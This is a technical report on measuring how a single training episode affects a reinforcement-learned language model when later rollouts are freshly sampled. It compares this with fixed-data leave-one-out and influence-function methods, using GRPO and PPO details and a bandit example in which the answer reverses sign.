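# Retraining with freshly sampled rollouts to measure an episode's total effect on a reinforcement-learned policy

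## How a policy trained on its own rollouts shapes its later training data

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. It is now a standard stage of training for language models, after they have learned to predict text. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model produces the attempts, each update also changes the attempts used in later updates. This makes it hard to determine how much any single attempt contributed to the finished model.

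When a language model trained this way develops an unwanted habit, an engineer may find an early attempt that showed the habit and earned a high reward, but the model might have developed the habit without it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often, starting with GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. The company traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this signal tended to favour outputs with creature words over outputs to the same problem without them. This explains what pushed the training process as a whole towards goblins, but not whether the habit would have taken hold without a particular early output that mentioned one.

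The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). An *episode*, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task sampled from the policy, with the reward it received. Each *round* of training samples a batch of episodes from the current policy and updates the policy on them. An *outcome measure* is a number computed from the final policy, such as its expected reward or the share of its answers that mention a goblin. The engineer wants to know how different the outcome measure would be if a particular episode had never entered training.

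Some evidence suggests that chance events during training can matter this much. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the hints were right half the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs did. Runs with the same hint accuracy used the same reward rule and settings but different random seeds, which affect the sampling of answers, among other things. The different results across seeds show that chance affected the outcome, but not that any one of the 12,800 answers sampled in each run was responsible.

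### How an episode enters the update

The basic update rule is the policy gradient. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its most common estimator as

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\right].$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, which for a language model is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average. $\hat g$ is an average over the batch, and the parameters take a small step in its direction. An episode with a positive advantage therefore raises the probability of its own tokens, including tokens that had nothing to do with its success. If a correct explanation of a software bug happens to mention a goblin, the update makes the word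 "goblin" more likely too.

Most of the work described here uses one of two refinements of this rule. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch and limits how far they move the policy. PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability under the policy that produced the batch, and clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside an interval $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$. Another version replaces the clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones.

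Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a close relative of PPO that first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It does without the extra network that PPO uses to estimate advantages. Instead, it samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. In the notation of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

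$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

An episode's weight in a GRPO update depends on the other answers in its group as well as on its own reward. In a group of eight where one answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

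### Leaving one example out of a fixed dataset

Outside reinforcement learning, a standard way to measure the effect of one training example is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example and comparing the results. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) considers a model whose parameters $\hat\theta$ minimize the average loss $L$ over $n$ training points. Minimizing the loss without point $z$ gives parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$, so removing the point changes an outcome measure $f$ by $f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta)$.

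Retraining once for every point is too slow for most purposes, so Koh and Liang used a first-order approximation from robust statistics, the influence function. The idea is to give $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss and work out how the minimum moves:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_{\varepsilon,z}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

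The matrix $H$, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the average loss. Roughly, it measures how strongly the rest of the data resist a move in each direction. Removing a point amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, which gives

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand side can be computed from the existing model, so no retraining is necessary. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (shaped like a single bowl). Under those conditions the approximation can be very accurate. Koh and Liang tested it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images. They picked the 500 images with the largest predicted influence on one test image and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted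 and actual changes matched closely. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, presents the formula as background to a method for valuing rollouts.

Leave-one-out retraining and the influence function both assume that deleting one example leaves the other $n-1$ unchanged. This holds for a fixed dataset, where deleting one picture of a seven does not alter the other 54,999 pictures, but it fails for a policy that learns from its own rollouts. Deleting an episode from round 3 changes the policy that samples round 4, so the episodes of round 4 and every later round may change as well. A more accurate Hessian would not account for these changes, and neither would exact retraining if the later rounds still used the episodes saved from the original run.

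### The loop from episode to policy to later episodes

Suppose that in round 3 the policy samples an answer that compares a bug to a goblin, and this answer receives the highest reward in its group. The update makes the answer's tokens more likely and, because all prompts share the same parameters, may also make similar phrases more likely in answers to other prompts. In round 4, the changed policy samples a few more goblin comparisons than it otherwise would have. The next update makes these comparisons even more likely if they receive higher rewards than the other answers in their groups, and less likely if they receive lower ones.

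OpenAI saw signs of this spread. The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature words rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without that prompt. Some rollouts also ended up in the data for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example texts. The case therefore combines the loop inside reinforcement learning with the reuse of outputs in other stages of training.

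Several recent works describe how the loop behaves on average across many episodes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour that appears in a fraction $\pi$ of rollouts and has mean advantage $\bar A$ gains log-weight $\kappa\eta\,\pi\bar A$ per GRPO batch, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. At equal advantage, a behaviour twice as common gains log-weight twice as fast. Soubki and colleagues show that, for traits that can be read off the text, the change in a trait over one update exactly equals the covariance, across the policy's outputs, between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplied each output's probability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers another framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. None of these works isolates the contribution of one episode, which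 requires comparing the run with another run that lacks that episode.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) uses a two-step bandit to distinguish two ways of comparing training with and without an update. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses between "arms" with unknown payoffs. Here, the learner pulls an arm, updates its policy on the reward, and pulls again. One method cancels the first update but keeps the original second pull and its reward. The other cancels the first update and lets the altered learner make its own second pull. The two methods agree when the dataset is fixed, but they generally differ in the bandit.

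Suppose the first arm always pays 1, the second always pays 0, and the learner starts at even odds. In Rege's version of the bandit, a pull that pays 1 raises the log-odds of that arm by a step size (here 0.5) divided by the probability of pulling it, and a pull that pays 0 changes nothing. The learner pulls the good arm first, which raises its probability of choosing that arm from 0.50 to 0.73. After the second pull, the probability averages 0.81. Without the first update, a learner trained on the original learner's second pulls ends at 0.67 on average. If it makes its own second pull, it ends at 0.62 on average, because it chooses the good arm less often and so has fewer successes to learn from. The effect of the first update is therefore 0.14 when the original second pulls are reused and 0.20 when the altered learner makes its own.

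The *fixed-data effect* of removing the episode is the change in the outcome measure when later data is held fixed. The *total effect*, which the next section defines formally, is the change when later data is sampled again from the altered policy. The rest of this report is about the total effect, which is also what the engineer with the goblin problem needs, because a model that had never trained on the early goblin would have written different answers later in training. Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs.

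### Earlier work on systems that shape their own data

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) distinguished replaying a log from letting a system run, in a study of the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing. The choice of ads affects what users click, whether they come back and what advertisers bid later, all of which affect the data for training future models. Replay works well for an image classifier, because an engineer can run any new classifier on the old images and count its errors. Bottou and colleagues observed that, in general, replay requires knowing every dependency on every causal path from the change to the measurement. The ad system doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody has a formula for how users would react to pages they never saw.

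A language model trained with reinforcement learning is often easier to study in this respect, because the developer has the policy, the update rule and usually the means of computing rewards. The developer can therefore sample the later rounds again, although doing so takes a lot of compute.

Data attribution traces a model's behaviour to individual training examples. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended it to online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps collecting new data as it learns. They thought retraining would take too much computation. They also noted that existing gradient-based methods omit a training example's effect on later data, and that the resulting errors may compound exponentially over rounds. Sampling is random and non-differentiable, so one cannot simply differentiate through it to include this effect.

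Their solution was to stay within a single round, where the collected records really are fixed. For a record $z_i$, they add up a score over the gradient steps $j$ that use it:

$$I_i = \sum_{j} \left\langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j),\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta_j, z_i)\right\rangle.$$

The score is positive when training on the record moves the parameters in a direction that increases $f$. For $f$, they used either the log-probability of a particular action or a stand-in for the policy's expected return.

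In a small navigation game, the records with the most negative local scores tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign. Hu and colleagues then built a training method that discards records with negative scores in each round. Across their standard test environments, it needed 20–67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text, total runtime fell by a factor of about four. These results show that the scores help to choose data for the next update, but they do not establish how an early record affected the final policy.

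Hu and colleagues acknowledged this in their limitations section, writing that the framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation", mainly because of the circular dependence between data and model. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, suggests that the omission matters in practice. The group followed individual samples over longer stretches of training in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Some samples that steadied the lander looked harmful over a short horizon but proved beneficial over a long one, while other samples showed the reverse. Local scores also tended to overestimate the long-term value of samples from late in an episode.

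## Defining the alternative run: what is removed, kept and sampled again

The total effect of an episode is a difference between two continuations of the same training process. The *baseline run* keeps the episode and the *alternative run* leaves it out. They separate at the *fork*, just after the policy samples the batch containing the episode and before it learns from that batch. Both runs therefore begin with the same policy and the same answers.

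For a goblin answer sampled in round 3, the procedure is:

1. Restore the training state saved at the fork, including the policy, the optimizer's memory and the order of the upcoming prompts.
2. Remove the goblin answer from the batch.
3. Update the policy on the rest of the batch.
4. Sample the answers of round 4 from the changed policy, score them with the same reward rule, and update on them.
5. Repeat step 4 for every remaining round.
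6. Compute the outcome measure from the final policy, for example how often it mentions goblins on a fixed set of prompts.
7. Return to the fork and do the same with the goblin answer kept in.

Step 7 is necessary even though the original run already has a final policy, because that policy learned from one particular set of later rollouts, which may have favoured goblins by luck. The total effect is a difference between averages, so both runs need fresh rollouts and several repetitions.

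To restore the training state, the experimenter has to load the model, the position in any learning-rate schedule and, for PPO, the second network that estimates advantages. Some variants of GRPO keep a history of the rewards earned on each prompt, according to *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and this has to be restored too. The experimenter also needs the full text of the batch. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, studied a small language model whose training logs held only hashes (short fingerprints) of the rollouts, and therefore had to analyse newly sampled answers instead of the original ones.

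Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss. One of Nautiyal's runs resumed from a checkpoint of an earlier, interrupted attempt and mixed the two attempts' files. A simple test of whether the model had trained would have missed this, but Nautiyal caught it by checking that each run started fresh and produced the expected number of rollouts. In a fork comparison, a similar error could start the two runs from different points, and the resulting difference would look like an effect of the episode.

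The alternative run cannot always keep the later prompts in their original order. In dynamic sampling, the trainer discards prompts whose answers all earned the same reward and draws others until the batch is full. The prompts it keeps depend on the policy, so the alternative run has to select its own prompts by the same rule.

Hu and colleagues ran a one-round version of this procedure. They removed the records with negative local scores and retrained from that round's starting policy. This consistently improved test returns.

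### The formal definition

Rege describes training with two rules. Let $\theta_t$ be the learner's state at the start of round $t$, meaning everything it carries from one round to the next, and let $Z_t$ be the data it collects in that round. Then

$$Z_t \sim K_t^{\theta_t}(\,\cdot \mid Z_{1:t-1}), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U_t(\theta_t, Z_t, w_t).$$

The interaction law $K_t$ gives the probability of each possible set of data. It depends on the learner's state $\theta_t$, but would not if the dataset were fixed.

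$U_t$ is the update map, and the weight $w_t$ controls how much the learner takes from the data. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. With a weight of 0, the learner observes the data but does not learn from it.

Write $h = z_{1:t}$ for the history up to and including the round with the episode, and $F$ for the outcome measure. With all other weights at 1, the expected outcome is

$$\Psi(w; h) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta_{T+1}) \mid Z_{1:t} = h,\; w_t = w\right],$$

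where $T$ is the last round. The total effect is $\Psi(0;h) - \Psi(1;h)$. The expectation averages over everything that could happen after the fork, with each run sampling from its own policy. Both terms can use the same history because the weight acts only after the learner has observed $Z_t$, so changing it cannot alter the probability of anything earlier.

In the two-step bandit from the previous section, the history is the first pull of the good arm. The total effect is −0.20, which is negative because removing the update lowers the outcome.

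Most of Rege's theorems concern the slope of $\Psi$ at $w=1$, which describes the effect of slightly reducing the weight. Deletion reduces the weight to 0, and its effect can differ from what the slope predicts. The slope in the bandit is 0.154, so a straight-line extrapolation would predict that deletion has an effect of −0.15.

When a language model is trained with GRPO, each round collects a whole batch of episodes, so setting $w_t$ to 0 would remove all of them. To remove only one, the definition must give each episode in the batch its own weight in the update map. The other episodes stay in $h$ because the policy sampled them before the update.

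### How much of the history to hold fixed

The definition holds fixed everything up to the fork and nothing after it. If we also held later samples fixed, we would be answering the fixed-data question instead. Suppose we fix both of the bandit learner's pulls. Nothing random remains, so the learner cannot pull a different arm when we remove the first update. If it pulled the good arm first and the bad arm second, it ends at 0.731 with that update and at 0.500 without it, a difference of −0.23. If it pulled the good arm twice, the difference is −0.11.

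If we hold less fixed, we no longer measure the effect of a particular episode. Suppose we condition on nothing and ask for the effect of removing "the first update". Half the time, the learner pulls the good arm first, and removing the update has an effect of −0.20. The other half, it pulls the bad arm, gets no reward and makes no update, so removal has no effect. The average effect over first pulls is −0.10, which is wrong for both of the pulls that could occur. Similarly, averaging over every batch the policy might have sampled in round 3 would include many batches without the goblin answer.

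### What it means to remove an episode

In GRPO, an answer affects the update through its own gradient and through the advantages of the other answers in its group. One of these contributions can be removed while the other is kept.

Take a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. (Some implementations divide by $n-1$ when they compute the standard deviation, as in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), which gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

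The experimenter can *mask* the successful answer, which means setting its gradient to zero and leaving the advantages alone. The three failures keep their −0.58, so the update still makes them less likely. Alternatively, the experimenter can *drop* the answer and recompute the group. The remaining rewards are 0, 0, 0, every advantage is zero, and the group produces no update at all. (A trainer that also penalizes KL divergence from a reference model may still make a small update for that reason.)

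Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive a formula that makes the difference clear. For rewards of 0 and 1, the update from one group is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $\bar s_+$ is the average direction that makes the successful answers more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the failures. Masking the only success deletes $\sigma \bar s_+$ and leaves $-\sigma \bar s_-$. Dropping it makes $\sigma$ zero, which deletes both.

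The simplest case is a prompt with only two possible answers, where the policy currently gives the correct one with probability 0.25. The table shows how much each version of the update raises the log-odds of the correct answer.

| Treatment of the successful answer | Advantages of the other three | Push towards the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | −0.58 each | 0.433 |
| Mask it, still dividing by four | −0.58 each | 0.108 |
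| Mask it, dividing by three | −0.58 each | 0.144 |
| Drop it and recompute the group | 0 each | 0 |
| Replace it with a new sample | −0.58 or 0 each | 0.433 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 |

Masking keeps a quarter of the original push even though the only correct answer no longer contributes a gradient. This happens because there are only two possible answers, so making the wrong one less likely must make the right one more likely. A language model has many possible wrong answers, so making one less likely could make another more likely instead. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more generally that, when training on failures, rejected answers alone do not determine where the probability should go.

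The ambiguity remains in variants of GRPO that subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. Each failure in the example is then compared with an average of 1/3, which is above zero only because of the success.

PPO raises a similar problem, because its value network also learns from the episode and is then used to estimate later advantages. If the episode were removed only from the policy's loss, it would still influence the policy through those estimates, so a full deletion has to remove it from the value network's loss as well.

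The right version depends on the question. Dropping the answer comes closest to what the engineer with the goblin problem wants. Masking isolates the effect of reinforcing the answer's own words. Replacing the answer with a new sample for the same prompt shows what would have happened if the policy had written something else at that moment. It keeps the group at its original size, but the result depends on the replacement, so the experimenter has to average over many replacements.

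Dropping an answer can also have side effects within the same round. Under dynamic sampling, the trainer would discard a group whose remaining rewards are 0, 0, 0 and sample answers to another prompt. If the trainer keeps a history of rewards for each prompt, the experimenter also has to delete the dropped answer's reward from that history.

### Batch size and the optimizer's memory

After removing an item, the experimenter has to decide what to divide the remaining gradients by. Liu and colleagues subtract the item's gradient but still divide by the original minibatch size $b$ (a minibatch is the part of a batch used for one gradient step), so every other item contributes as much to that step as before. In their language-model experiment, which used minibatches of eight, dividing by $b-1$ would increase each remaining item's contribution by 14%.

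This choice makes no difference in Koh and Liang's setting, because multiplying a whole loss function by a constant doesn't move its minimum. But reinforcement learning takes a limited number of steps, so the size of each step affects where the policy ends up.

Adam, the optimizer in many of these experiments, keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to get the size of each step. With the usual settings, 35% of a gradient's initial contribution to the first average remains after ten steps, and 37% of its initial contribution to the second remains after a thousand. A deleted episode would therefore have affected the size of many later steps, including those computed from other episodes.

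On the first step of training, Adam moves each parameter by almost the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. The pushes of 0.433 and 0.108 in the table would therefore produce the same movement, and the two runs would differ only from the next step on. Later in training, giving Adam a zero gradient is different from skipping the step, because Adam's average still contains earlier gradients, which keep moving the parameters.

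Retraining can handle all this without approximation. The experimenter restores both averages at the fork and lets Adam process the altered gradient as usual. Methods that estimate the effect without retraining have more difficulty. Hu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both derive their scores for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which in its basic form keeps no such averages, but apply them to runs that use Adam. In tests on supervised learning, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) corrected the largest source of error in a related family of methods by deriving a version for AdamW, a variant of Adam. It is not yet known whether the same correction would help in reinforcement learning.

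### Three choices that fix the question

Rege observes that papers on this subject often seem to disagree about methods when they are measuring different things. To state a question fully, one has to say what is removed, what happens to later data, and which outcome is measured.

| Work | What is removed | Later data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | One training example | Unchanged | Loss on a test example |
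| Hu and colleagues | One record from a round | None beyond that round | An action's probability or a stand-in for return, at a nearby checkpoint |
| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record in one minibatch | Sampled again | A stand-in for the final policy's return |
| Rege | The learning from one observed interaction | Sampled again | Any number computed from the final learner |
| Total effect of an episode | One episode, in all its uses | Sampled again | Any number computed from the final policy |

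The first choice, what to remove, affects how many training rounds change directly. Rege cites work on language models that studies the effect of a dataset sample, such as a prompt that comes up several times during training. Removing such a sample changes every round in which it would have appeared, whereas removing one answer to it directly changes a single round, and the prompt can still come up later.

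Removing several episodes is straightforward if they come from the same round. It is harder if they come from different rounds, because the alternative run samples new episodes after the first removal. If the experimenter removes an episode from round 3, the run may never produce the episode due for removal in round 7. The experimenter can instead remove any episodes that fit a rule.

Nautiyal tested removal of this kind with a planted habit. During training, some rollouts earned a bonus if they contained the nonsense word "QZXBT", which the model had begun to associate with another nonsense word, "frobnitz". Leaving out the rollouts that earned the bonus made the trained model give the planted response 15 to 35 percentage points less often across three seeds. Leaving out the same number of other, randomly chosen rollouts made no difference. The experiment measured the effect of a whole class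 of rollouts, and the effect of any single one could be far smaller.

Other options fall between unchanged and fully fresh data. Rege defines a version in which the altered policy shapes the data for a set number of rounds, and then the data follow the baseline policy's probabilities again.

Besides these three choices, a complete definition must specify the deletion rule. Two experimenters could both remove one GRPO answer, sample all later data again and measure the same outcome, but still get different results because one masks the answer and the other drops it.

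### Expected effects and single-run differences

The closest published relative of the total effect is RL-LOO, the leave-one-out quantity that Liu and colleagues define for reinforcement learning. Let $z^*$ be a record used in minibatch $l$ of round $k$. Then

$$\text{RL-LOO}^{(k,l)}(z^*; f) = f\big(\tilde\theta_T^{\,-z^*}\big) - f(\theta_T),$$

where $\theta_T$ is the final state of the original run, $\tilde\theta_T^{\,-z^*}$ is the final state after removing that one use of the record, and $f$ is the outcome measure. The definition includes the changes that the removal causes in later sampling. An earlier workshop paper by the same group had kept the later rollouts fixed, according to Rege.

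RL-LOO removes much less than an episode. In the group's language-model experiment, the trainer went through each round's 64 answers four times, so every answer entered four gradient steps. RL-LOO removes one of these uses and leaves the other three. In the simulated robot tasks, a record is a single time step. In the Ant task, the trainer went through the data 20 times, so an episode that filled one simulator's 512 steps in a round would have 10,240 separate uses. Adding up their RL-LOO values would not give the exact effect of removing the episode, because each removal changes the gradients at later steps.

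RL-LOO is also a difference between two individual runs, so it depends on chance. In the bandit, the original run ends at either 0.731 or 0.843, and a run without the first update ends at either 0.500 or 0.731. If the second pulls are independent, the difference between the two runs can be 0, −0.11, −0.23 or −0.34. Only the average over many pairs gives the total effect of −0.20. Sharing random numbers between the two runs would change how much these differences vary but not their average.

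Repeating only the alternative run, however many times, does not solve this, because the estimate still depends on the luck of the original run. If the original run ended at 0.731, comparing it with the average alternative, 0.616, gives a difference of −0.12. If it ended at 0.843, the difference is −0.23.

In practice, Liu and colleagues average over many retraining runs. They used 256 to estimate deletion effects in FrozenLake, a small navigation game, and 32 for each removed subset of data in two robot tasks. In both cases, the altered policy collected its own later rollouts. These averages are closer to Rege's expected effect than the single-run definition is. Liu and colleagues used the averages to test RL-IF, their method for estimating RL-LOO without retraining.

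The outcome measure also differs. For $f$, Liu and colleagues use a stand-in for expected return, computed from the original final policy's rollouts and advantage estimates. They reverse its sign, so a negative RL-LOO means that removing the record improves the policy. They prove that, with exact advantages, the stand-in matches the true change in return up to an error that grows with the square of the distance between the two final sets of parameters. This works well when the policies end up close together, but after many rounds of fresh rollouts they may be far apart, and measuring each final policy's return directly is then safer.

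## Why fresh rollouts can reverse the answer given by fixed data

Removing an episode changes both the policy going into later rounds and the rollouts that policy collects. The fixed-data effect leaves out the second change. If the second change has a larger effect in the opposite direction, an engineer who replays the saved rollouts will conclude that the episode discouraged a habit it actually encouraged, or the reverse. Rege derives a formula that separates the two changes and constructs a two-round bandit in which the answer reverses.

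### Splitting the total effect into parts

Let $c$ stand for one possible continuation of training, meaning all the rollouts and rewards of every round after the fork. Let $Q_w(c)$ be the probability that the run collects $c$ when the episode has weight $w$, and let $F_w(c)$ be the outcome measure after the learner has trained on $c$. The expected outcome is then

$$\Psi(w;h) = \sum_c Q_w(c)\,F_w(c).$$

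The weight appears twice because it affects both which data the learner is likely to collect and what the learner becomes after training on them. The product rule therefore gives a slope with two parts:

$$\left.\frac{d\Psi}{dw}\right|_{w=1} = \sum_c Q_1(c)\,F'_1(c) \;+\; \sum_c Q'_1(c)\,F_1(c),$$

where the primes are derivatives with respect to $w$. Lowering the weight by a small amount $\delta$ changes the expected outcome by $-\delta$ times this slope.

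The first sum keeps the baseline run's probabilities and changes only the learner, so it gives the average fixed-data effect. The second sum keeps the baseline learner's response to each continuation and changes only the probabilities, so it gives the *data-shift term*, the part of the total effect caused by the changed policy collecting different later rollouts. With a fixed dataset, $Q'_1$ is zero, so only the first sum remains.

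The data-shift term behaves like a covariance. Probabilities add up to 1, so if some continuations become more likely, others must become less likely by the same total amount. The term is large when the continuations that gain probability end in very different policies from those that lose it. In the goblin example, removing the early answer makes continuations full of goblins less likely. The term is large if those continuations end in models that mention goblins constantly, and small if later training removes the habit anyway.

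These formulas describe a small change in weight. For full deletion, we can compare $w=0$ with $w=1$ directly:

$$\begin{aligned}\Psi(0;h)-\Psi(1;h) = {}&\sum_c Q_1(c)\,[F_0(c)-F_1(c)]\\ &+ \sum_c [Q_0(c)-Q_1(c)]\,F_1(c)\\ &+ \sum_c [Q_0(c)-Q_1(c)]\,[F_0(c)-F_1(c)].\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines are the average fixed-data effect and the data-shift term for deletion. The third is an interaction term, needed because deleting the episode may have a different fixed-data effect on the altered policy's rollouts than on the baseline run's. The slope has no such term because both brackets shrink in proportion to $\delta$, so their product shrinks with $\delta^2$. The deletion formula is exact and needs no derivatives, so it also holds for PPO, whose clipping makes the loss non-differentiable at some points.

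### A bandit in which the two answers disagree

Rege's bandit uses the same update rule as before with different numbers. Let $p$ be the probability of pulling arm 1 rather than arm 0, and $\eta$ the step size. A rewarded pull of arm 1 adds $\eta/p$ to the log-odds of arm 1, a rewarded pull of arm 0 subtracts $\eta/(1-p)$, and an unrewarded pull changes nothing.

The learner starts at $p = 1/4$, or log-odds of $-\ln 3$. In the first round it pulls arm 1 and receives a reward of 1. The first step size is $(\ln 3)/4$, so the update adds $\ln 3$ to the log-odds and brings the learner to $p = 1/2$. This pull is the episode to be deleted. Without its update, the learner enters the second round still at $p = 1/4$.

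Rege's proof uses this first round and leaves the numbers for the second round open. Suppose that the second step size is 1.5, arm 1 always pays, and arm 0 pays 95% of the time. The outcome measure is the final probability of pulling arm 1. Only three things can happen in the second round:

| Second pull | Probability with the first update | Probability without it | Final $p$ with the first update | Final $p$ without it |
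|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, pays | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Arm 0, pays | 0.475 | 0.7125 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Arm 0, does not pay | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Each learner can be combined with each set of probabilities, which gives four averages:

| | Second pulls made at $p=1/2$ (baseline) | Second pulls made at $p=1/4$ (altered) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner with the first update | 0.5113 | 0.2907 |
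| Learner without the first update | 0.5231 | 0.2883 |

The baseline run is at the top left and the alternative run at the bottom right. Deleting the update but keeping the baseline pulls (down the left column) raises the final probability of arm 1 by 0.012. Changing only the pulls (along the top row) lowers it by 0.221. The interaction term is −0.014, and the total effect is −0.223.

An engineer who replayed the saved pulls would find that, on average, the rewarded pull of arm 1 had made the learner slightly less inclined towards that arm, but with fresh pulls would find that it had made the learner much more inclined towards it.

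A single saved run could be even more misleading than the average. In half of all baseline runs, the second pull is a paid pull of arm 1, and the fixed-data effect is +0.040. In another 47.5%, the effect is −0.004. In the remaining 2.5%, when arm 0 fails to pay, it is −0.25. The fixed-data effect comes close to the total effect only in this last group, and this is a coincidence.

The interaction term matters mainly for full deletion. Reducing the first update's weight by a tenth gives a fixed-data effect of +0.0017, a data-shift term of −0.0242 and an interaction term of −0.00006. Extrapolating linearly from the slopes at $w=1$ to full deletion gives +0.017 for the fixed-data effect and −0.242 for the data shift. Their sum, −0.225, is almost right, but partly because the errors in the two parts cancel.

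The effect also looks much smaller when measured by the final policy's expected reward. The arms are almost equally good, so the expected reward is $0.95 + 0.05p$, and every effect shrinks by a factor of 20. Deleting the episode lowers the learner's expected reward by about 0.011, whereas the fixed-data calculation predicts an increase of about 0.0006. The signs still disagree, but the effects make little practical difference in this bandit.

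### Why the fixed-data effect has the wrong sign

The answer reverses because the learner divides by the probability of the pull, which is known as importance weighting. A learner that seldom pulls an arm gets few chances to learn from it, so importance weighting makes each step larger to compensate. When the learner makes its own pulls, the larger steps offset the fewer pulls. At $p=1/2$, the baseline learner pulls arm 1 half the time and moves its log-odds by 3 each time, which averages 1.5. At $p=1/4$, the altered learner would pull arm 1 a quarter of the time and move its log-odds by 6, which also averages 1.5.

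Holding the data fixed removes this balance. The altered learner now receives rewarded pulls of arm 1 half the time, twice as often as it would make them, but still moves by 6 on each one, so the average push towards arm 1 doubles to 3. It also receives pulls of arm 0 less often than it would make them, and takes smaller steps on those because it assigns them a high probability.

| | Average push towards arm 1 | Average push towards arm 0 | Net push |
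|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline learner, own pulls | 1.5 | 1.425 | +0.075 |
| Altered learner, own pulls | 1.5 | 1.425 | +0.075 |
| Altered learner, baseline pulls | 3 | 0.95 | +2.05 |

When arm 1 yields a reward in the second round, the altered learner starts 1.10 behind the baseline learner in log-odds and finishes 1.90 ahead. It overtakes the baseline learner only because it trains on data it would have been unlikely to collect and treats them as rare samples from its own policy.

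The fixed-data effect therefore depends on which probability the replay divides by. Suppose the log also recorded the baseline learner's probability of making each pull, and the altered learner divided by that instead of by its own. Every paid pull would then move both learners by 3. The altered learner would stay 1.10 behind throughout, and the fixed-data effect would be −0.062, the same sign as the total effect. The total effect would still be −0.223, because a learner that makes its own pulls has only one probability to divide by.

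In language model training, PPO and most versions of GRPO compare a token's current probability with its probability under the policy that produced the batch. If a replay uses the stored probabilities, a rollout that has become less likely under the altered policy gets a smaller weight in the update, or none if clipping removes it. If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities from the altered policy, this correction disappears. Two engineers could therefore replay the same rollouts and get different fixed-data effects. Neither choice involves the division by a small probability that causes the reversal in the bandit.

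### The sign-reversal theorem and its conditions

Rege's theorem states that, in a two-round bandit of this kind, the average fixed-data effect and the total effect have opposite signs for some payoff rates. The theorem covers only small changes in weight, but the calculation above shows that the reversal can also occur when an episode is deleted entirely.

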